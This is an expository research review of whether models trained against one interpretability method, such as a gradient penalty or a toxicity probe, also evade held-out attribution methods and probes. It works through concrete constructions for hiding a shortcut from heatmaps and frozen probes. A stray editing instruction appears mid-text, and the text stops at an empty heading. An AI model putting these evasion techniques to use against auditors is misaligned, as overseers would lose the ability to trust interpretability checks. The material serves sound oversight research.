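# Whether evading one interpretability method also defeats methods held out of training

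## The question and the tools involved

Interpretability methods are used to find out what a trained neural network bases its outputs on. Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to the output; on an image, the scores form a heatmap. Other methods use the network's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. Developers mostly apply these methods after training, as a check, but they can also build a method into training and reward the model when the method gives the reading they want. It is then an open question whether methods left out of that training still give correct readings of the finished model.

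Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and put a coloured square in the upper-left corner. The classifier has to identify which of ten kinds of garment is shown. In the most extreme version, the colour matches the garment in 95 percent of training images, which makes the square a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. Suppose a classifier learns to use the square. Its developer computes a gradient heatmap, sees that the corner is highlighted, and retrains with a penalty on any gradient there. If the new heatmap no longer highlights the corner, the classifier may have learned to recognise garments, or it may still use the square in a way the gradient doesn't show. The question is whether a second method, which the developer never penalised, would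 reveal any remaining use of the square.

Here the gradient is the trained-against method, because its reading was part of the training objective. A held-out method is any attribution method or test whose reading played no part in training. If the gradient's reading improved because the behaviour improved, the result is a correction. If the reading improved but the behaviour stayed the same, the result is evasion, which does not imply that the model intended it. Evasion transfers if a held-out method is also misled.

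### What each tool reads

The input gradient is the rate at which an output changes when each input value changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated a class score near a given image by a linear function and took the size of each pixel's coefficient as its importance. This takes one backward pass through the network and requires a differentiable model. The resulting importance map describes only the effects of small changes. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, point out that it shows what would make an image more or less like a car, not what makes it a car now.

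Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example where the difference is total. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. If x were the brightness of the corner square, the gradient map would leave the corner blank. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ (for images, usually a black one) to the input:

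$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient, ½, times the distance, 2, is 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. The method needs the same access as the plain gradient and takes 20 to 300 gradient calls.

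*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes its gradients deeper in the network, at the last convolutional layer. Each convolutional layer in an image classifier produces feature maps, grids that record where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map in that last layer and averages it over positions to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part to produce a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells in two standard networks. The auditor needs the last convolutional layer's activations as well as its gradients.

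Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does not use gradients. It starts from the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, keeping the total constant (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*). In the basic rule, neuron k passes to neuron i the share $a_i w_{ik} / \sum_h a_h w_{hk}$ of its relevance, where $a_i$ is the activation of i and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of the connection from i to k. The auditor therefore needs the weights and activations of every layer.

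LIME needs only the model's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into patches of similar pixels, grey out random subsets of them, and record the model's output for each altered image. They then fit a simple linear model to these results, giving more weight to images close to the original, and use its coefficients as the patches' scores. Because LIME explains a label by which patches are present or absent, it can't explain, for example, why a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

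A perturbation test removes or changes parts of the input and measures how the output changes, so output access is again enough. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image and observed the classifier's output. Samek and colleagues used this idea to test heatmaps. They overwrote regions of the image with random values, starting with the regions the heatmap scored highest, and measured how fast the class score fell. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the score may fall simply because the network was not trained on such damaged images.

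Probes are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as toxicity, from a model's activations. They require access to the activations and labelled examples. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network, which must take measurements without influencing the model. Training against a probe deliberately breaks this condition by using the probe's measurements to change the model.

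### The explanation penalty

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, wrote the developer's penalty into the training loss like this:

$$L = \sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

Here n runs over examples, k over classes, d over input values and i over the model's weights θ. The first term is the usual classification loss, which is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability ŷ. The second term, the explanation penalty, squares the input gradient of the summed log-probabilities wherever the mask A is 1. A is 1 for input values that a person has marked as irrelevant (in the running example, the pixels of the corner square) and 0 everywhere else, so the term penalizes steep responses to the square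 but not to the garment. The third term keeps the weights small.

The constant λ₁ sets the weight of the penalty. Ross and colleagues advise raising it until the first two terms are about the same size, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. Values ten times larger or smaller made little difference, but a far larger value reduced the model's accuracy to chance. They chose gradients partly for speed, since training needs a new explanation for every image at every pass. On their digit images, a gradient explanation took 0.000045 seconds and a LIME explanation took 1.54 seconds.

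They reasoned that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then forcing the explanations to fit what experts know should bring the behaviour into line too, as it did in their own tests. But the penalty depends on the gradient only at the training images. In one of their datasets, the corner swatch has the grey level 255 − 25y for the digit y, so the training images contain just ten swatch shades, 25 levels apart. A function that is flat around each of these shades and jumps in between would have zero gradient at every training swatch and still determine the digit from the shade. The penalty permits such a function, but whether training ever produces one is an empirical question.

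Dembinsky and colleagues give the general form of the loss as a prediction loss plus λ times a loss that compares an explanation of the model with a target explanation. A developer who wants to correct the model uses the true labels in the prediction loss and the garment's outline as the target explanation. Someone who wants to mislead an auditor can keep the same target but instead reward agreement with the predictions of the old model, which used the shortcut. The form also covers training a language model against a probe if the probe's output replaces the heatmap.

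### Four outcomes

Suppose the map that the model was trained against no longer shows the shortcut, and an auditor applies a held-out method. It then matters whether the model stopped using the shortcut and whether the held-out method still shows it.

| | Held-out method still reports the shortcut | Held-out method gives a clean reading |
|---|---|---|
| Model no longer uses the shortcut | Correction, with a false alarm | Correction, and the held-out method agrees |
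| Model still uses the shortcut | Evasion, which the held-out method exposes | Transfer of evasion: both readings mislead |

An auditor who has only the two readings cannot tell which row of the table applies, because both maps are clean whether the model has been repaired or evasion has transferred. A third heatmap would add a column to the table without resolving this ambiguity.

What separates the rows is a test of behaviour. Dembinsky and colleagues use two. They assign the square's colour at random and measure accuracy again; a model that depended on the colour gets worse. They also show the model the garment alone on a plain background, and the square alone, and subtract the second accuracy from the first. In the square-only images the colour always matches the class, so a model that relies entirely on it could score 100 percent, and one that ignores it should score about 10, the rate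 of guessing among ten classes. I would trust the randomised colours somewhat more — no: 

strike this sentence, which slipped into the first person.

Randomising the square's colour is the safer test, because each image still looks like one from the training set, where some squares had the wrong colour. A lone square on a plain background resembles nothing in training, so Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to damaged images applies to it. An auditor can use either test only if they already suspect the square, which is why heatmaps and probes matter in practice despite their weaknesses.

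Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Dembinsky and colleagues apply it to explanation penalties, where agreement between the heatmap and the garment's outline stands in for the behaviour the developer wants. Once training optimises that agreement directly, it can increase without producing the behaviour. The law does not directly apply to a held-out method, which was never a target. But training alters the whole model, so a method that depends on similar quantities to the penalised one may also go wrong.

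### Information present and information used

A held-out probe can raise a false alarm by detecting a property that the model does not use. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so its accuracy shows that the activations correlate with a property, but not that the property plays any part in the model's predictions.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from context, uses the grammatical information that probes can find in its activations. They fitted a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this until new probes did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words. A probe identified the beginnings of phrases with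 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for guessing, but deleting that information left word prediction accuracy at 94 percent. A probe identified fine-grained parts of speech with 90 percent accuracy, and deleting that information cut word prediction accuracy from 94 percent to 12. Deletion itself caused some of that drop, since removing the same number of random directions cut accuracy to 56 percent.

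The deletion procedure was imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random deletions hurt the main task more than the targeted ones did in two of three cases, and that more precise methods removed this problem. Other work supports the distinction itself. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer with 74 percent accuracy on trials where the model had just given a wrong one.

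A corrected garment classifier may likewise encode the square's colour in its activations without using it. Heatmaps are a more direct attempt to measure use, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that attribution methods can disagree substantially on the same input. A difference between a second method's map and the penalised one is therefore weak evidence of evasion unless the auditor also knows what the second method showed before the penalty.

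### Three kinds of held-out tool

The held-out method closest to the training objective is another copy of the same method. For example, a developer can fit several toxicity probes on different samples of data, train the model against some, and hold one out. The held-out probe has the same form and uses the same activations, so it may well miss the same things. Plain input gradients have no fitted parameters, so there are no separate copies to hold out.

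Different interpretability methods compute different things from the same model. Ross and colleagues compared LIME with the gradient. Dembinsky and colleagues penalised the gradient and then compared six attribution methods, five of them held out of training. Held-out methods vary a good deal in how closely they resemble the penalised one. SmoothGrad, one of the five, is nearly the same as the gradient because it averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, whereas LIME does not use gradients.

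Refitting applies to tools with learned parts, especially probes. A frozen probe is fitted before training and left unchanged, so it can fail simply because training moved the information to a different direction in the activations. A probe refitted on the trained model learns the new direction. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) considers both held-out and retrained probes for this reason. Refitting requires labelled examples, and when a refitted linear probe detects nothing, that rules out only linearly encoded information at the layer probed.

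Any of these can serve as a reserved audit tool, which is a method the developer keeps out of training so they can use it to check the finished model. Researchers disagree about whether interpretability tools should be used in training at all.

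## Why methods might fail together or separately

The value of an audit method held out of training depends on what it has in common with the method used in training. Some attribution methods look different but compute the same number, so a model that evades one also evades the other. Other methods overlap only in part, so one can show nothing while another still reveals the shortcut. Researchers can settle many of these cases with a few lines of algebra, without running an experiment.

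### Methods that share a computation

LRP uses no gradients, as *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) notes, but its results often match those of a gradient method. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved that in a large class of networks, the basic LRP rule gives each input a score exactly equal to its value times its gradient.

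The proof is short for a network of ReLU units without biases (a bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted inputs). Unit k receives $z_k = \sum_h a_h w_{hk}$ and outputs $a_k = \max(0, z_k)$. Let S be the class score, and suppose that at some layer the relevance of every unit equals its activation times its gradient, $R_k = a_k\,\partial S/\partial a_k$. This holds at the output, where the relevance is S itself and the gradient is 1. One layer further back, the basic rule gives

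$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{z_k}\,R_k = a_i \sum_k w_{ik}\,\frac{a_k}{z_k}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_k}$$

The ratio $a_k/z_k$ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not, so it equals the slope of the ReLU. The sum is therefore the chain rule's expression for $\partial S/\partial a_i$, and $R_i = a_i\,\partial S/\partial a_i$. Repeating the step down to the pixels gives $x_i\,\partial S/\partial x_i$, known as gradient times input.

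For example, suppose the inputs are x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the hidden units are ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) = 5 and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = 0, and the score is twice the first unit plus the second, which is 10. LRP assigns all 10 to the first unit, then 6/5 of that to x₁ and −1/5 to x₂, so the attributions are 12 and −2. The gradient is (4, −2), and multiplying it by the inputs gives the same attributions.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) generalizes this result. LRP always equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio f(z)/z replaces the slope of each unit's activation function f. The ratio equals the slope for ReLU but not for tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. At z = 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.01 and the ratio is 0.33. In ReLU networks with biases, LRP still equals the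 input times the ordinary gradient as long as the denominator includes the biases, but part of the relevance then goes to the biases, so the pixel scores no longer sum to S.

The proof doesn't cover the other LRP rules that practitioners often use, which treat positive and negative weights differently. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, applied the basic rule only in the fully connected layers, but still report that training a model to mislead LRP also misled Grad-CAM and the gradient.

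In a ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients computed from a black image are equal to gradient times input. Doubling the input to such a network doubles its output, so the gradient is the same at every point on the line from the black image to the input, and averaging it along that line changes nothing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) note this in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. They remove the biases so that integrated gradients need only one gradient computation, and report little loss of accuracy. If a developer penalised the gradient in such a network and held out integrated gradients from black for the audit, the audit would not be an independent test, because a pixel with zero gradient gets zero from both methods.

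Most networks have biases, and these can make the methods give different results. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) finds that the implicit biases, which come from normalisation layers, are often much larger than the explicit ones. Training against gradient times input also constrains the gradient less than it seems to. A black pixel has the value 0, so its gradient times input is 0 however steep the gradient is, and the training puts no pressure on the gradient at that pixel.

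Grad-CAM, as Selvaraju and colleagues define it, uses the gradient of the class score at the last convolutional layer, so it shares only the computation above that layer with the input gradient. By the chain rule, the input gradient is that same gradient multiplied by the rate at which the layer's feature maps respond to each pixel. If the layers above the last convolution level off, both methods produce blank maps. If the levelling off happens lower in the network, the input gradient vanishes, but Grad-CAM can still highlight the corner, because the feature maps there are active and the class score still depends on them. The penalty does not specify where in the network training should make its change, so either outcome is possible.

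### A shortcut that the gradient misses

Let x₂ be 1 if the corner square indicates the class and 0 if it does not, and let a two-class model compute the logit (the score before conversion to a probability)

$$z = g + 10\tanh\big(20(x_2 - 0.5)\big)$$

Here g is the garment's contribution, which stays between −3 and 3. If g = 2, the logit is 12 when x₂ = 1 and −8 when x₂ = 0, so the model is nearly certain of one class in the first case and of the other class in the second. The square decides every prediction, yet the slope with respect to x₂ is only 200/cosh²(10), or about 0.0000016, at both values. Since x₂ takes no other values in the data, this gradient is practically zero on every training image. Integrated gradients from 0 to 1 cross the steep part in the middle and assign x₂ a score of about 20.

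A ReLU network can build nearly the same step out of two units, ReLU(40x₂ − 10) − ReLU(40x₂ − 30) − 10, which also runs from −10 to 10. The readings for x₂ at x₂ = 1 are then:

| Method | tanh version | ReLU version |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.0000016 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.0000016 | 0 |
| Basic LRP, biases included | 20 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from x₂ = 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Drop in the logit when x₂ is set to 0 | 20 | 20 |

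Basic LRP assigns x₂ different relevance in the tanh and ReLU versions. In the tanh version, the unit receives 20 from x₂ and −10 from its bias, so LRP divides the unit's relevance of 10 into 20 for x₂ and −10 for the bias. In the ReLU version, x₂ gets 40 through one unit and −40 through the other, for a total of 0. Whether LRP counts as a separate check on the gradient therefore depends on the activation function, so an auditor should find out which one the network uses before relying on LRP.

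The saturation has to happen inside the logit. It might seem that a model could satisfy the penalty of Ross and colleagues merely by becoming very confident, since the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, also levels off. Suppose the shortcut enters linearly, as 20(x₂ − 0.5), so that the logit at x₂ = 1 is again 12. The gradient of the probability p is 20p(1 − p), about 0.0001. But the penalty uses log-probabilities, summed over the classes:

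$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_2}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_2}$$

As p approaches 1, the factor 1 − 2p approaches −1, and the gradient's magnitude stays at about 20. Squaring it and multiplying by their usual λ₁ of 1,000 adds 400,000 to the loss for this one image, while the tanh version adds about 0.000000003. Hesse and colleagues likewise say that the log-probability penalty is more stable than a plain gradient penalty but still suffers from saturation.

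Altering a network can also change heatmaps computed from its logits without changing those computed from its probabilities, after the softmax. Adding the same function of the image to every class's logit changes no probability, so *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes that someone can give the logits almost any gradients without changing how the network classifies images. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an altered network whose logit heatmaps highlight the upper-left corner whatever the picture shows, while its post-softmax heatmaps remain unchanged. The same method could hide a square in the corner by subtracting the square's contribution to the winning logit from every logit. It would not help a network evade Ross and colleagues' penalty, because the common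 term cancels in the log-probabilities. An auditor can guard against it by computing the heatmap from log-probabilities or from differences between logits.

### What completeness guarantees

Integrated gradients detected the saturated shortcut because it satisfies completeness, which means its scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). If only x₂ differs between the baseline and the input, x₂ must receive the whole change in output, even if the function is flat at the end of the path. Completeness also provides a way to check the numerical approximation, which replaces the integral with a sum over points on the path. In the tanh example, 20 evenly spaced points give 20.04, but five give 5.7 because they skip most of the steep part. Sundararajan and colleagues advise comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in output and adding points if the two disagree.

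If several inputs differ from the baseline, completeness fixes the total and says nothing about the split. Let x₁ indicate the garment and x₂ the shortcut, each 0 or 1, and let

$$F(x_1,x_2) = x_2 + (x_1-x_2)\,b(x_1-x_2)$$

where b is a smooth function that equals 1 near zero and 0 once x₁ and x₂ differ by more than a half. On all four possible inputs F equals x₂, so the garment makes no difference to the output. But on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) the slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Integrated gradients therefore give the garment 1 and the shortcut 0, which sums correctly to 1. The plain gradient at (1, 1) is wrong in the same way. Setting x₂ to 0 exposes the dependence at once, since the output falls from 1 to 0, and setting x₁ to 0 leaves it at 1.

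This function would pass a gradient penalty on x₂ only if garment and shortcut agree in every training image. At a mismatched input such as (0, 1), the slope for x₂ is 1 again. This is a reason to keep some mismatched images in the training set, although a function that also saturates could be flat even there.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that integrating along any path, not just the straight line, satisfies completeness. A path that raises x₁ before x₂ goes through (1, 0) and gives the shortcut the full credit of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs alike, but they admit that some disagreements between methods are a matter of taste. For example, for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit, while a method from economics that averages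 over orderings of the inputs gives each input half.

Integrated gradients scores also depend on the baseline. Each score contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the input and the baseline, so with a black baseline a black square gets a score of zero, however much the model relies on it. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that received the same handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. The networks had identical outputs and gradients. Integrated gradients produced different maps for the two networks with an all-zero baseline, but the same map with a black image as the baseline. Someone who chooses the encoding and knows the auditor's baseline can therefore change the map without changing the model's behaviour.

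### Directions that the data leave free

Two papers with overlapping authors use geometry to explain why heatmaps can change so easily while outputs do not. One studies changes to the image, and the other studies changes to the model.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) kept the network fixed and changed a picture of a dog almost invisibly, so that it got the heatmap of a cat while the network's output stayed nearly the same. The images that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot. They prove that this change is at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. To limit the curvature, they compute the heatmap with a smoothed version of ReLU. SmoothGrad, which averages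 over noisy copies of the image, has much the same effect.

Smoothing helps only if the noise reaches the edge of the flat region around each data point, which in the tanh example is half a unit away. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives x₂ an average gradient of about 0.004, while noise of 0.25 gives about 4.5. An auditor who holds out SmoothGrad after a gradient penalty may therefore find either that the penalty defeats it or that it still works, depending on the noise level, which most people leave at its default.

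In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) changed the model rather than the images. They assume that real data lie on a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, inside the space of all possible inputs. Most arrangements of pixels are noise that no camera would record. Training and testing determine the model's output on the surface, and therefore its slope along the surface, but not its slope in the far more numerous directions that lead off it.

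If real data lie on a d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional input space, then for any classifier and any target heatmap there is a second classifier with the same output on all real data whose gradient map differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D. This bound assumes scores scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The d components along the surface are fixed and may each be wrong by up to 1, while the other D − d match the target exactly. For 784-pixel pictures of clothing, Anders and colleagues approximated the surface by 30 directions, which would make the bound about 0.04. They prove the theorem for the gradient, gradient times input and basic LRP. The theorem proves only that such classifiers exist, but training produced them in their image experiments, and a single one misled the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

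In their smallest example, a bank scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 on gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and 0.1 on income, which is plain discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. That term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), so gender almost disappears from a chart of relative importance.

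Integrated gradients from a zero baseline do no better here. For a man with an income of 0.5, they give gender 0.9, income 200.05 and taxes −200. These sum to the correct score of 0.95, so they satisfy completeness, but the chart is still misleading. A careless perturbation test has the same weakness. Setting income to zero without changing taxes lowers the score by 200.05, but it creates an applicant who cannot exist. Changing gender lowers the score by 1.8, and changing income and taxes together, as they would change in reality, lowers it by 0.05. Only comparisons between possible applicants show what the bank is doing. LIME also switches features on and off independently, so it has the same problem as the careless test.

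Anders and colleagues propose projecting the gradient onto the data surface and discarding the rest. Two models that agree on the surface have the same slopes along it, so their projected gradients are equal. For the bank, both versions of the model have a projected gradient of (0.90, 0.09, 0.03), and gender dominates again. The researchers had to estimate the surface for images. For the simpler datasets, they fitted a flat patch to each image's nearest neighbours. For CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the neighbours were too dissimilar, so they trained another kind of network, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. Someone who knows about the projection can train against the projected maps too, but this worked much less well in the researchers' tests.

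An explanation penalty on the absolute size of the gradient would still register the bank's full slope for gender, because the bank hid that slope among larger numbers without reducing it from 0.9. To evade such a penalty, a model must flatten its response to the shortcut itself, and whether it can depends on the data. If the square's shade varies continuously across the training images, the slope of the prediction along the shade is a slope along the data surface. The gradients of the square's pixels must add up to that slope, so they cannot all be zero while the prediction depends on the shade. If there are only ten shades, as in the digit images of Ross and colleagues, or if the feature is 0 or 1, the data do not determine the slope at each value. The saturated shortcut relies on this, and projection cannot repair it because the gradient for x₂ is already close to zero before the projection.

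A developer can also remove the freedom by specifying the model's output near the data as well as on it. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, add examples near the data to training and require the prediction to stay constant when the input moves at right angles to its current explanation. This made heatmaps more stable and lowered accuracy by a point or two at most. But they tested the defense against altered images, not retrained models, and a developer who wants to mislead an auditor can leave out the extra examples.

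### Probes that share a direction

A simpler reason probes can fail together is that they rely on some of the same coordinates. Suppose a model's activations at some layer have two coordinates, x and y, with benign requests at (0, 0) and harmful ones at (2, 1). Three probes separate them: the first fires when x exceeds 1, the second when y exceeds 0.5, and the third when x + y exceeds 1.5. The developer trains the model against the first probe. The quickest way to stop it from firing is to reduce x, so training shifts the harmful requests to (0, 1). The third probe then stops firing too, because x + y is now only 1, but the second still fires.

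| Probe | Score for harmful requests before | Score after | Fires after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-against: first coordinate > 1 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Held-out: second coordinate > 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Held-out: sum > 1.5 | 3 | 1 | No |
| Refitted on the new activations, e.g. second coordinate > 0.5 | – | 1 | Yes |

Evasion transfers to a held-out probe to the extent that the probe's direction overlaps with the movement in the activations. The probe on the second coordinate has no overlap, so its score doesn't change. The probe on the sum started 1.5 points above its threshold and loses 2 points, which puts its score below the threshold. Copies of the same toxicity probe will tend to point in similar directions, so holding one out of training may help little.

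The probe on the sum still distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones better than the table suggests. It scores harmful requests 1 and benign ones 0, so it ranks them perfectly and only its threshold needs to change. Researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This probe still has an AUROC of 1, while the probe the model was trained against has dropped to 0.5. An auditor who uses a fixed threshold would therefore report that the model evades the probe on the sum, while a researcher who uses AUROC would report that it does not.

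A refitted probe can still separate the two groups, but they are now 1 apart instead of 2.24. If each request scattered around its point with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both coordinates, the best linear probe's AUROC would fall from 0.999 to 0.92. If training had moved the harmful requests all the way to (0, 0), no probe at this layer could find them. The exact condition under which every linear probe fails is part of the work on removing concepts. But if the model's later layers rely on the distinction and can't get it any other way, merging the two groups would change what the model does, which would be closer to a correction than to evasion.

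A frozen probe can also fail when the model has lost no information and its output has not changed. Let h be the activations at a point where one linear map feeds directly into another, and let W be the weights that read them. Replace h with Mh, where M is any invertible matrix, and W with WM⁻¹. Since WM⁻¹Mh = Wh, everything downstream is unchanged. With M = −I in the example, the original harmful requests move from (2, 1) to (−2, −1), and all three probes stop flagging them. Their AUROC is then 0, which is a useful warning sign because a detector that ranks every pair backwards is clearly still picking up the information. Other choices of M may make the scores look like noise. After a ReLU, fewer choices of M preserve the output, but the network can still reorder its units, which is enough to break a probe fitted to the old order.

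If training changes the activations by an invertible linear map M, a linear probe can be refitted to undo the effect. Replacing its old weights w with (M⁻¹)ᵀw gives every input its old score. So if a frozen held-out probe stops firing after training, little can be concluded until someone refits it.

Changes of basis don't affect the input gradient, integrated gradients, LIME or perturbation tests, since these depend only on how the output varies with the input. LRP isn't guaranteed to be unaffected in general, since Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks with identical outputs but different LRP scores. An auditor whose frozen probes no longer detect anything can therefore still use input-level methods to look for a marked shortcut, but these methods help little with a property such as toxicity, which has no fixed place in the input.

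## Experiments that alter attributions while keeping the predictions

A model trained with an explanation penalty can produce a clean heatmap by changing its behaviour or by changing only the heatmap. Several experiments from 2019 and 2020 removed much of this ambiguity. Researchers retrained models so that one attribution method gave a misleading map, while rewarding them for classifying as well as before. If the map changes but the predictions stay the same, the model probably still relies on the same inputs, and the new map is evasion. Researchers can then apply held-out methods to test whether the evasion transfers.

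The researchers kept the predictions fixed with varying success. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, altered text classifiers that still agreed with the originals on 98 to 99 percent of examples in the two tasks they compared. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, altered classifiers of personal records, changing 7 to 19 percent of their predictions. Heo and colleagues report only that accuracy barely changed. This is weaker evidence that the predictions stayed the same, because two classifiers that are each right on 75 percent of images can disagree on up to half of them.

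### Three image networks

Heo and colleagues retrained VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, which sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. In each run they trained against either LRP or Grad-CAM, then applied both methods and the gradient to the altered network. They computed the maps at a late layer, so "gradient" here means the gradient at that layer, not at the pixels.

In what they call passive fooling, they tried to make the map uninformative. They tested three versions: highlighting a frame around the edge of the image, lowering the scores of the pixels that the original map scored highest, and moving the map's centre of mass away from its original position. In active fooling, they tried to make the map false. They assembled pictures containing both an African elephant and a fire engine, and trained the network so that the map for "elephant" highlighted the fire engine and vice versa.

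Their measure, the fooling success rate, is the share of test images on which the altered map passes a threshold:

- For the frame, the mean squared difference between the map and a frame-shaped mask must be at most 0.2. The frame is a seventh of the image wide, so a blank map would score 0.49 and no uniform map could get below 0.25.
- For the highest-scoring pixels, the loss that measures their remaining scores must be at most 0.3.
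- The centre of mass must move by at least a tenth of the image's diagonal.
- For the swap, the new elephant map must resemble the old fire-engine map more than the old elephant map, by at least 0.5 in rank correlation.

Heo and colleagues set these thresholds by eye, comparing the losses with the pictures during training. They measured passive fooling on 10,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set and active fooling on 200 assembled pictures.

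Accuracy fell only slightly. The original networks' top prediction was correct on 72 to 76 percent of the validation images. Heo and colleagues report a drop of around 2 percentage points; across their 24 altered networks, it averages 1.6 points and never exceeds 3.1. The table gives the success rates for passive fooling in percent, with rates above 50 for held-out methods in bold.

| Network and aim | Trained against LRP: LRP | Grad-CAM (held out) | Gradient (held out) | Trained against Grad-CAM: Grad-CAM | LRP (held out) | Gradient (held out) |
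|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, frame | 87.5 | 0.8 | **66.8** | 89.2 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| VGG19, top pixels | 96.3 | 31.5 | 9.8 | 96.0 | 30.9 | 0.1 |
| VGG19, centre | 99.9 | 49.9 | 15.4 | 81.0 | **66.3** | 0.1 |
| ResNet50, frame | 83.2 | 42.1 | **81.1** | 97.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50, top pixels | 61.5 | 46.3 | 19.3 | 99.9 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| ResNet50, centre | 63.3 | **66.4** | **50.3** | 67.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
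| DenseNet121, frame | 26.6 | 35.7 | **88.2** | 81.8 | 0.4 | **92.1** |
| DenseNet121, top pixels | 53.8 | **62.3** | **66.7** | 98.3 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| DenseNet121, centre | 51.9 | **66.8** | 28.8 | 72.7 | 21.8 | 29.2 |

The abstract states without qualification that the fooling transfers to other interpretation methods. In the table, 10 of the 36 held-out readings exceed 50 percent. These are 8 of the 18 readings taken after training against LRP and 2 of the 18 taken after training against Grad-CAM. The 50 percent threshold is arbitrary (49.9 and 50.3 fall on opposite sides of it), but the medians also differ sharply, at about 48 percent for LRP and 1 percent for Grad-CAM. The body of the paper qualifies the abstract's claim, noting that fooling Grad-CAM affects the other two methods less.

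One of the two high readings for Grad-CAM is doubtful. On DenseNet121, the gradient map passed the frame test on about 90 percent of images whichever method Heo and colleagues trained against, even though training against LRP misled LRP on only 27 percent. They give no success rates for the unaltered networks. An unaltered network would score zero on the centre and swap tests, because these compare its map with the original one, but its gradient map may already have highlighted the frame, in which case the 92.1 percent reading is not evidence of transfer.

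### Swapping the elephant and the fire engine

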